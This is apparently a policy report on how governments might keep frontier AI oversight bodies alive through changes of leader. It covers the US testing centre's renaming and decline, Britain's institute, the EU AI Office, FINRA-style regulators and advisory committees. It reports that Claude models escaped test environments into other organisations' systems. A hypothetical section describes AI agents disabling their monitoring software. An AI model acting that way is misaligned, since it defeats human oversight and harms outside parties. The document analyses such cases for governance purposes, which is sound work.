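Lifelong accountability addresses short terms in office more directly. Under rules issued in August 2015, the Party can punish leaders for serious environmental damage even after they have moved, won promotion or retired, so officials can no longer assume that their successors will take all the blame. The rules are likely to work best for a single reckless decision that can be traced to the official who signed it. Damage that builds up over 20 years would involve about six Party secretaries at the average tenure of 3.3 years, and each could blame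 the others. The rules also don't reward a leader for starting something useful that a successor will finish.

The Party continues to add to the evaluation system. Takshashila Institution's *The Beautiful China Paradox* describes new measures that link officials' careers to "Beautiful China", Xi's environmental programme. Each addition leaves officials less time for other work. *Pressure on officials will hinder policy in China* (2018) predicted that officials under such pressure would become indifferent to matters without a target, and AI safety still has no target.

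## What happened to government AI safety bodies when leaders changed

Other governments, like China's, cannot give an AI regulator a target comparable to a central bank's 2% inflation target, because there is no agreed way to measure how close an AI system is to escaping human control. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examined a federal law proposed by OpenAI that covers loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Khan found no accepted measure of either danger, and OpenAI's proposal left the government to develop one later with the companies it would be measuring. The term "AI safety" also has at least four meanings, according to Wallsten (2026) in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, ranging from research on making systems pursue the intended goals to the design of institutions.

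People also disagree about when the danger from AI will come, and whether it will come at all. Wallsten quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, as calling both confident optimists and confident pessimists crazy and saying, "We really don't know." Climate scientists, by contrast, can at least estimate how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes.

Feedback may come too late to help. A central bank can soon correct a mistaken interest rate, but a government that misjudges an AI system capable of evading control might not get a second attempt. Waiting to learn more is also risky. Wallsten cites Callander's argument that policymakers regulating a new industry are racing to learn enough to act before companies gain enough political power to shape the rules.

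### A danger within one leader's term

In June 2026 OpenAI reported early signs of recursive self-improvement and expected it to create problems existing institutions could not handle. AI companies gain attention and investment by describing their products as powerful, so their forecasts deserve some caution. But if OpenAI is right, some of these problems may arrive while today's leaders are still in office.

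Short horizons would matter less if the benefits of precautions came sooner. The insecure leader in the earlier turnover example gave a benefit ten years away a weight of only 0.08, but would give one three years away a weight of (0.97 × 0.8)^3 ≈ 0.47. Even a leader who cared only about their time in office would then have reason to take precautions.

The US government was badly prepared for a serious AI danger that arrived within a single president's term. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 greatly increased AI's ability to carry out large cyberattacks autonomously. Experts had warned for more than a year that this was close, but the White House still had to improvise a task force, and weeks after Mythos was released, the agency that defends critical infrastructure had no access to it. Short horizons do not explain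 this failure very well, since the harm was likely to fall on the same administration that had neglected the danger.

### Rivalry and uncertainty

Competition gives even a patient leader a reason to avoid precautions. Suppose two countries are developing advanced AI, and each adds 5 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe in which each would lose 100 units. A country that takes precautions adds no risk but loses 2 units from delayed benefits. If only one country skips precautions, it gains 8 units from its lead and the other loses 8. The numbers are invented, and each cell gives the result for country A.

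| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | −2 | −15 |
| A races | +3 | −10 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore race and end up with −10 when they could have had −2. This result does not depend on discounting, and leaders with perfectly secure jobs would reach it too.

The result depends on how likely the leaders think a catastrophe is. If each country's racing added more than 10 percentage points to the risk, a country would be better off being careful even if it acted alone. Experts disagree by much more than the gap between 5 and 10 points, so two equally patient leaders could choose opposite policies because they believed different advisers.

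Governments talk as if they are in a technology race. Wallsten quotes Donald Trump's aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and Xi Jinping's call for a "whole-of-nation" approach. Companies face the same pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew an unconditional promise not to train models above certain levels of capability without proven safeguards, citing competition as a reason. This resembles the time inconsistency problem, except that the behaviour of rivals made the promise hard to keep.

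A government body that tests AI models can give leaders better estimates of the risk, though it cannot end an AI race. Several governments created such bodies in 2023 and 2024, and most of these bodies have since been through a change of leader.

### The American institute and the order behind it

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained models using more than a set amount of computing power. The same week, his administration announced an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, without a law from Congress creating it. The institute could not order companies to do anything, so it relied on voluntary agreements. It announced the first of these, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security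 Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI*.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the reporting duty ended less than 15 months after it began. The institute's director left in February, but the institute stayed open because it was a unit of the Commerce Department and its existence did not depend on the order. It also announced a research partnership that month with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models.

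### A new name in June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick needed only an announcement to change the institute's name and priorities. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. CAISI stayed within NIST and kept its voluntary agreements with developers. It was to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, look for hidden vulnerabilities in foreign AI, and defend American companies against burdensome regulation abroad.

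Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name, with support from both parties. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from reducing long-term risk to promoting speed and competitiveness.

Each is right about part of the mandate. Testing of weapons-related abilities continued, and it bears directly on catastrophic AI risk. But the list of tasks did not mention loss of control, and the word "demonstrable" makes it easy to postpone work on a danger that nobody has yet seen.

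The centre did a lot of testing under its new name. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, which lets testers find out what a model can do if someone bypasses its safeguards.

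### Money and directors

Congress gave the centre little money. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the statement that accompanied the 2026 budget, under which NIST was to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, but "up to" $10 million on CAISI. This wording protected the centre less than NIST's AI work in general, because it set a maximum for CAISI but no minimum.

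Trump's science adviser told Congress in January 2026 that CAISI could benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop (2026). In June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to write the centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the bill's funding insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it fivefold, which he then withdrew.

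| Annual sum | What it represents |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The most CAISI could receive from the 2026 budget |
| About $15 million | The same, plus a share of a loan from a federal technology fund |
| $20 million | The House bill, for each year from 2027 to 2032 |
| $27 million | The president's request for 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate of what the centre's tasks would cost |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment |

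Most of the tasks behind IFP's estimate come from the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. That plan is not binding, so the centre could not use it to demand the money.

The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 one lasted only days. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, cited a Washington Post report that officials had pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The director of NIST has since done both jobs. For-cause protection might have kept Fall's predecessor in the post, but it could not have stopped Fall from resigning.

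### The executive order of June 2026

Alarm over Mythos led Trump to sign an order on testing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, but the order gave the main role to other agencies. Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models are powerful enough to be covered. The director bases this decision on classified tests of the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing.

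The order does not name CAISI. It lists the commerce secretary, acting through NIST, among the officials whom the agencies must consult. Trump had called off the signing of a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, found two notable changes in the final order, which added the commerce secretary and cut the government's period of access from 90 days to 30.

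Hatheway (2026) had warned a month earlier, in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, that a review without consequences would not be oversight. The government did have a stronger power in export controls. InternetUA reports that the Commerce Department used them in June to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and a related model, Fable, then lifted the restrictions by the end of the month, when Lutnick said he was satisfied with the company's security plans. A government can therefore stop a frontier model without a safety institute, but outsiders cannot easily check its reasons. The next president could also revoke the June order as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's.

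### Reports that stopped

By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why CAISI no longer published its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order of 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence", and that autumn CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

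In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff at the US government's AI safety centre to report to it informally (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics feared officials might alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, since a president may listen more to a body whose reports he can keep private.

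Some work has continued in public. The partnership with Scale AI has continued through both name changes, and in October it produced a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale ran the test on about 30 models. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous. The government had chosen chemistry as the subject, but Scale announced the results.

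Much of the centre's decline took place in 2026, under the same administration that had redesigned it a year before. It lost two directors, stopped publishing reports and was left out of the main order on frontier AI. Safeguards that apply only when a new administration takes over would not have prevented any of this.

### Britain's institute

The British institute has fared much better with an equally weak legal basis. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set it up in November 2023 within the science and technology department, without legislation. It survived Labour's election victory in July 2024. Labour ministers had spoken of making it more independent by statute, but they had not done so when they renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. They dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work and put more emphasis on crime and national security. Its programme still explicitly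 included loss of control over AI, unlike the American centre's new list of tasks.

Andy Burnham's arrival as prime minister in 2026 was a mild test of whether Britain's institute would survive a change of leader, because he came from the same party as Keir Starmer. That November, the Associated Press still described the institute as the counterpart of CAISI, the American centre, and put its budget at roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of total government spending.

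No British leader has tried to close the institute, so its record is little evidence of what would happen if one did. Ministers could close it or merge it with another body without asking Parliament to repeal a law.

### The European Union's AI Office

The European Commission created the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, but the office's work is based on legislation. The AI Act, passed later that year, gave the Commission power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and impose fines. A new Commission could reorganise the office, but the Commission would still have to enforce the Act until the European Parliament and the member states agreed to change it.

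The Act has not prevented delay. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months. The proposal left largely unchanged the duties on the most capable models, which matter most for catastrophic risk, and it would have given the AI Office more to supervise. The Commission has also withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for harm caused by AI, as Wallsten notes. It could do that alone because the liability proposal had never become law, whereas to delay the Act it had to ask legislators in public.

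Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the Act and when it proposed the delay, so the pressure to loosen the rules came without a change of leader. She has not yet been succeeded by someone hostile to the Act.

### China's network

China has no single equivalent of these bodies. In February 2025 several universities and research institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that represents them in dealings with safety institutes abroad. The government has proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation, which Wallsten describes as an alternative to the Western-led process. Xi has been in power throughout, so nobody knows whether this work would continue under another leader.

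### Would a statute have helped?

What happened to Biden's order supports the view that statutes protect policies better than executive orders do. Trump ended the order's reporting duty on his own, but he would have needed Congress to repeal the same duty in a statute. The European delay did have to go through legislators. Wallsten calls AI bodies housed in government politically fragile and says the American institute was "dismantled and repurposed" in under two years.

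The British institute has kept its budget and its work through two changes of prime minister without a statute, so political support can be enough while it lasts. A statute can also preserve a body that has little left to do, as happened when Australia's Climate Change Authority lost most of its staff. A law that gave CAISSI a name and authorised $20 million a year would not guarantee the money, because Congress would still have to appropriate it. To prevent what happened in 2026, the law would also have had to require the centre to publish its findings and give it a director whom officials could not easily remove.

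The rival explanation is that these bodies survive when they are useful to national security. This fits the addition of "security" to the names in Britain and in the House bill, and it fits the tests that the Trump administration kept. But it does not explain why the president passed over CAISI in his June 2026 order, just when AI-driven cyberattacks had become an urgent security problem. Most likely, usefulness to national security protects the work more than the body that does it. Once testing became important enough, the president gave the leading role to the NSA, which has far more money and influence.

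A safety body that survives by focusing on national security may be unable to publish its findings, because security work tends to be secret. Publishing is a watchdog's main way of putting pressure on a government. Security agencies are also likely to concentrate on attacks by identifiable enemies, and may pay less attention to an AI system that escapes its developers' control.

Industry support may explain the centre's survival equally well. Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government, leading developers agreed to its tests, and OpenAI urged policymakers to give it more money. Companies that want a single federal tester have an interest in keeping one, much as bondholders have an interest in an independent central bank. But bondholders lose money when the central bank is weak, whereas AI companies may prefer a tester that can help them and cannot stop a release.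 Khan points out that under OpenAI's proposal, evaluation by the centre would be compulsory, but the centre could not block a model, and a company could release the model if the evaluation was not finished by the deadline.

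## Could an AI regulator be made independent of the leader?

A president can redirect the American testing centre at any time because it answers to a cabinet secretary. An independent regulator with the power to stop a dangerous model would be harder to sideline. Central banks are the obvious precedent. They had a goal that a legislature could write down, a tool they could use without anyone's approval, quick results, expert staff, and supporters who deterred interference. An AI regulator could have the tool and, with enough money, the staff, but it would start without most of the other advantages.

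### How far the central bank model fits

AI safety is a popular goal but, unlike an inflation target, has no agreed measure. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) cites a finding that 80% of US adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if that slows progress. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that models soon get top scores on fixed tests, and that a model can change after it is certified. They would rather certify a company's procedures and its continuous monitoring. An auditor can check those, although a company might follow every procedure and still lose control of a model.

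An order to withhold a model can take effect as quickly as a change in interest rates, and it has to reach only a few companies. The Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic in June 2026 worked this way. But such an order comes too late if the company is already using a dangerous model internally, and it does not bind foreign developers, some of whom publish models for anyone to download. It is also less gradual and less even in its effects than monetary policy. A central bank can move rates by a quarter of a point for everyone, whereas blocking a release keeps one company's product off the market and helps its rivals.

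Nobody can count the catastrophes a regulator prevents, so feedback on its work would have to come from near misses. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. A regular count of these would be the nearest equivalent to the monthly inflation figure. But the companies supply the reports, so a rise could mean worse behaviour or just more honest reporting.

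Expertise depends on money and access to models. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, the $10 million ceiling that Congress set for the American centre in 2026 would pay for ten engineers and leave nothing for computers. Testers also see unreleased models only when a company agrees. A law could provide more funding and require companies to give testers access.

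Outside supporters are harder to create. Unlike the bondholders who defend a central bank, AI investors might gain if a president told a regulator to approve a doubtful model. Banks worried about cyberattacks and AI companies tired of unpredictable decisions both wanted a steadier system in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. In July, though, a strong new Chinese model set off a fall in AI shares, and officials hurried to give the industry more clarity. This kind of market pressure favours predictable rules, but not necessarily strict ones.

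### What the Supreme Court left possible

For-cause protection would probably not stop a president from firing the head of an American AI regulator. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a federal trade commissioner Trump had dismissed, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, as Thomas notes. The dispute was about who controls executive power, and a body that licenses or blocks AI models appears to exercise it. In a 2025 order, the court set the Federal Reserve apart as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" that follows the tradition of the country's first national banks, but a new AI regulator would have no such history.

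Congress still has several forms to choose from, each with its own weakness.

| Form | Could it stop a release? | Could the president dismiss its leaders? | How a hostile president could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agency | Yes | Yes | Replace the head |
| Board with quorum and supermajority rules | Yes | Yes | Dismiss members and leave the seats empty |
| Advisory body serving Congress | No | No | Ignore its advice and withhold information |
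| Private body under federal supervision | Yes, subject to review | Not directly | Put pressure on it through the supervising agency |

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, is a model for an advisory body. Its head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. This arrangement also means the office cannot give orders, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress may not give executive power to an official whom Congress can remove. Congress can also close an advisory body by cutting its funding. The Office of Technology Assessment advised legislators on science for two decades, then closed in 1995 after a new majority defunded it.

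Even if the president can dismiss regulators, quorum and supermajority rules make the dismissals less useful. Suppose a board of five needs three members to act and four votes to loosen a safety standard. A president who dismissed every dissenter would still need the Senate to confirm replacements before the board could loosen the standard.

The effect of emptying the board depends on whether companies need its approval to release a model. If they do, an empty board stops all releases, and the companies will press the president to fill it. If the board instead has to vote to stop a release, a president can allow every release by dismissing three members. Requiring approval protects safety better, but it would also let a president halt the whole industry by leaving seats empty, so Congress may be reluctant to adopt it.

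A private body avoids the problem if its leaders are not government officials, which depends on who appoints them. The board that oversees company auditors is legally a private non-profit corporation, but the SEC, the agency that regulates financial markets, appoints its members. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the board as part of the government and struck down part of its members' protection from dismissal.

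### How a FINRA for AI would work

The best-known private regulator is FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Firms must join it to trade securities. Their fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, and the SEC supervises it. Thomas proposed a similar regulator for AI in April 2026 and set out a detailed design in July.

Suppose a company trains a model that may be able to help people make biological weapons. If the training used at least 10²⁶ computing operations, the law would require the company to be a member of the regulator. The regulator's technical staff would already have drafted the tests, with some help from experts on loan from the companies. Its board and the supervising agency would both have approved them, since no rule could be binding without government approval.

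A separate team would then examine the company, even if it planned to use the model only internally. If the model failed, the company could not deploy it. A company that disputed the finding would first try to reach a settlement. After that, it could appeal a formal decision to the board, then to the supervising agency, and finally to a federal court. The agency would also keep the power to impose the heaviest penalties, such as suspending a model already on sale.

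A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the regulator, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. No single developer could then threaten to stop paying. The law would set both a minimum and a maximum for the levy, a protection that the American testing centre lacks.

Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry ones by two or three. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. The supervising agency could veto a new governor but would not appoint one, which may be enough to distinguish this board from the auditors' board in the 2010 case. But the statute would have to name the first governors or set up a committee to choose them, so whoever controlled Congress that year would have a lot of influence over the first board.

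### The proposals in December 2026

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his version on 14 July. According to Nguyen and colleagues, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to deploy a model in the United States. Industry would pay, and a board of independent technical experts would review the models under federal oversight. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, but in early December it still appeared to be a proposal.

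Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would have reported to the SEC. It became public three days after Hassabis's. Claims Journal noted that it was still unclear what tests the plan would require, who would fund the regulator and how much the SEC would control. A draft executive order for a self-regulatory body then circulated inside the administration, but by August it had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Thomas thinks a president could sponsor a voluntary version under existing law, but that compulsory membership and binding rules need a statute.

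On 29 September Trump and leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to set up internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no regulatory requirements and that Trump said AI firms should police themselves. The accord takes the auditors from the FINRA idea but leaves out the supervising agency. A company that ignored it would not be fined, though it would be embarrassed and might anger the president.

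In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions and consumer groups opposed it. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

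Obernolte and Trahan moved part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk among the bill's requirements, which vary with the size of the developer. As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Neither the draft nor the FRONTIER Act appears to have become law since. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to start again.

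### A government regulator that expires after nine years

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to keep the main powers. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that each large developer publish a safety framework covering five kinds of risk, including loss of control. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for the frameworks, and government examiners would test models and inspect the companies. Private verifiers could take over some of the checking later, but they would never write rules or impose penalties. The proposal has not yet been drafted as a bill.

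In an emergency, the government could order a company to stop developing a model, using it internally or selling it. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

These safeguards protect companies from a government that intervenes too readily. A leader who wanted to ignore a danger could decline to issue the order, and no court would review that decision. ARI also offers some protection against such a leader, because the regulator could not drop any of the five risks or allow lower safety margins than before. But officials whom the president can dismiss would still carry out the examinations, and they could do them badly without changing a rule.

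The whole scheme would expire nine years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The expiry date would force legislators to reconsider rules that were written in 2027 and may be useless for the AI of 2036. But it would also help a hostile leader, because opponents could wait for the law to run out instead of winning the majority in both houses needed to repeal it. The president could also veto a renewal, and Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override the veto.

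### Capture by the companies

The most common objection to an industry-funded regulator is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the sellers of securities paid the agencies that rated those securities. They also worry that independent board members may gradually acquire conflicts of interest.

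Thomas relies on the independent majority and on rivalry between companies. Every rule burdens some developers more than others, so at least one developer will usually want it enforced. New independent governors would need the support of both the industry governors and the existing independent governors, so that companies would respect them.

That last rule lets the industry veto its own watchdogs, so a tough critic of the companies might never get a seat. The argument from rivalry is also only partly convincing, because developers may disagree about a particular test and still all prefer easier tests. In the 1994 Nasdaq scandal, dealers who were supposed to compete avoided quoting certain prices, which kept their profit on each trade high. The SEC responded by requiring more public members on the self-regulator's board. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, and a dozen companies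 can quietly coordinate more easily than 3,000 can, though Thomas replies that a dozen are also easier to watch.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that money from outside the industry pay for deciding what "safe" means, that companies pay for shared testing equipment, and that public-interest institutions run the tests. Companies would commit funding and access to their models together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. This looks like a better answer to capture than changing the make-up of a board, but if Congress supplies the outside money, the regulator would again depend on annual budgets.

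### Control through the supervising agency

Even if a president cannot control a private board, which may be the case, he or she can still influence it through the agency that supervises it. Thomas accepts that the supervisor's attitude "will always track the party in power". The supervisor would approve the board's rules and budget. It could also ask the board for a new rule by a deadline and write its own if the board's answer was inadequate. A president who wanted weaker tests could have the supervisor demand them through that procedure. Thomas's safeguards are a legal limit on the subjects the supervisor may change, public comment, a duty to give reasons, and court review. These would make the change visible and slow down a hostile president, perhaps by a year or two, but would not stop one who was willing to wait.

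Congress cannot solve this by weakening the supervisor, because courts let private bodies help to regulate only while public officials keep the final authority. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, describes how the same pressure changed finance. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman compared its powers to a shotgun behind the door, for use if the exchanges failed to govern themselves. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to change the exchanges' rules and enforce the law directly. A federal appeals court has since found that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. A private AI regulator might also have to wait for the government before it could block a release, and the delay would matter most in an emergency.

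Frazier also worries about accountability, because a private body whose leaders no voter had chosen could keep a product worth billions of dollars off the market. Thomas answers that companies could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a court. Appeals protect the companies, but they do less for members of the public who think the regulator accepts too much risk. Paul Tucker's conditions for delegation would also leave choices about society's values to elected politicians, and how much danger to accept in return for faster progress is one of those choices.

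Frazier would set up several smaller private bodies instead of one. A body for cyber risks would answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks would answer to the health department. The government would keep the power to suspend a model or shut a company out. Specialist agencies would understand the tests better, but no existing department is an obvious choice to oversee loss of control, so this system could neglect the danger that most needs a regulator. The supervising agencies would also all still answer to the same president.

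### Parliamentary systems and the European Union

In Britain the main obstacle would be political. Parliament could create an AI regulator, protect its head from dismissal without cause and let it block models, and no court could strike the law down. But a later majority could repeal it just as easily. The Bank of England's independence also rests on ordinary legislation, and it has survived changes of government since 1998, partly because ending it would alarm investors. Similar support would matter more to a British AI regulator than clever legal design.

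The European Union already has a regulator that national leaders cannot dismiss. Its treaties require members of the European Commission, which enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, to be independent of their governments, so an election in one country changes little. But the Commission is a political body with other aims, including economic growth. Moving the work to a separate agency would be difficult because the EU's court has since 1958 limited how much discretion lawmakers may give such agencies. Thomas notes that the AI Act leaves technical standards to private organisations made up mostly of industry participants, so the risk of capture exists there too. Giving an AI regulator the same protection as the European Central Bank would require a treaty change ratified by every member state.

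## An advisory committee or commissioner for AI risk

A watchdog cannot stop a company from selling a product, so it may need less legal protection than a regulator. Britain's Climate Change Committee is a natural model, because ministers must respond to it publicly by a fixed date. The AI committee described below is a hypothetical example of how that design would work, and some of its features come from existing bodies.

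### Members, access and deadlines

Suppose a parliament passes a law creating a committee of nine experts. Each serves a single nine-year term and one leaves every year, so a new prime minister would need five years to replace a majority. A cross-party group of MPs chooses the members and may dismiss them only for misconduct or incapacity. Members stay until their successors are appointed, so a leader cannot empty the committee by making no appointments, which is how the Knesset left the post of Israel's commissioner vacant.

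The members must also be independent of AI companies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars experts on the EU's AI panel from working for an AI provider during their term. The UN only requires candidates for its panel to disclose conflicts of interest, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies. The European rule excludes many people who know the newest models well, but it suits a committee that may have to criticise particular developers.

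In *Foundations for the Future*, Stix (2021) distinguishes investigators who see only what is public or volunteered from those with a legal right to internal documents. The committee would need that right. It would test models before release, as well as models a company uses only internally, and developers would have to report serious incidents to it within three days. It would also need its own engineers and computers because, Stix argues, a body without them relies on companies to tell it what the technology can do. Stix offers a conceptual framework with examples and does not test whether better-equipped bodies give better advice.

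Each March the committee would send parliament a report on the risks. It could cover the same ground as the American catastrophic risk assessments. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* requires those assessments to estimate likelihood and consequences separately, explain what limits those estimates, and include a forecast for the next ten years. The government would have 60 days to accept or reject each of the report's recommendations and give its reasons.

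The committee could also issue an urgent warning at any time by majority vote, with a reply due in 14 days. Requiring all nine members to agree would often make warnings late. The UN panel cautioned in its first report that by the time evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

### A warning that a new leader rejects

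Imagine that in February two developers report that AI agents in internal tests switched off the software monitoring them. The committee demands the records, and its engineers run the same test 200 times on last year's model and 200 times on an unreleased one. The old model never disables the monitor, and the new one does so six times. If both models were equally likely to disable it, there would be less than a 2% chance that all six cases came from the new one.

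On 1 March seven of the nine members vote to issue a warning. They recommend a law requiring developers to run monitoring software on separate machines that the agents cannot reach. The other two members publish a dissent arguing that six cases are too few to justify a law. The government accepts the recommendation on 12 March and starts drafting the law.

In May an election brings in a prime minister who campaigned against AI regulation. The committee's law gives a new government 60 days to confirm or replace its predecessor's replies, so that it can't leave the old reply standing and drop the draft without telling anyone. Parliament must vote on any rejection. The prime minister rejects the warning, arguing that a 3% failure rate in an artificial test proves little and that the rule would slow domestic companies. The governing party has a majority, so parliament approves the rejection.

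Developers are then free to ignore the warning. If the government had missed its deadline, a court could have ordered it to reply, but judges would be unlikely to decide whether its reasons were good enough. The procedure puts MPs on record, and the committee will repeat the test for its next report. If the new model's successor disables the monitor 20 times in 200, the prime minister will need a better reason. This matters to a leader who expects to be in office when something goes wrong, or who cares about being blamed afterwards, but it would do little to persuade one who thinks the committee is mistaken.

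The prime minister could also repeal the law or cut the committee's budget. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that visible crises draw money and experts away from prevention until institutions can no longer do it, and that AI systems built to attract attention will make this worse. Sahoo proposes giving prevention bodies constitutionally protected budgets that only a supermajority could change.

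Most of this is argument. In Sahoo's simulation, protected budgets delay an irreversible loss of human decision-making capacity from about 18 years to 38, but that result depends on the assumed rates of loss. Sahoo assumes that an institution loses 17% of its capacity a year if it delegates everything to AI and leaves its own expertise unused, so less than half remains after four years.

The paper's only data are American budget figures that Sahoo sorted into prevention and crisis spending. Prevention supposedly fell from 86% of federal spending in 2007 to 52% in 2024. But the amounts given for prevention, $150 billion and $92 billion, imply total federal spending of about $175 billion in each year, when the government spent trillions. Australia's Climate Change Authority is better evidence for protecting a watchdog's budget, because it lost most of its staff even though the law that created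 it stayed in force.

### Who has to answer the existing reports

Governments already receive expert reports on AI risk from several sources, but few of them have to reply.

| Source | Frequency | Who must respond | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Second edition in 2026 | Nobody | No consequence |
| UN scientific panel | Yearly, plus shorter briefs | Nobody | No consequence |
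| EU scientific panel | Whenever a majority votes for an alert | The EU's AI Office, within two weeks | No stated penalty |
| US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Every ten years | Nobody | No consequence |

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. More than 100 experts wrote the 2026 edition, with the backing of over 30 countries and international organisations. According to Wallsten, it found that twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but it could not establish whether the frameworks reduced risk. The report summarises research for all governments, so no minister has to treat it as advice on a particular decision.

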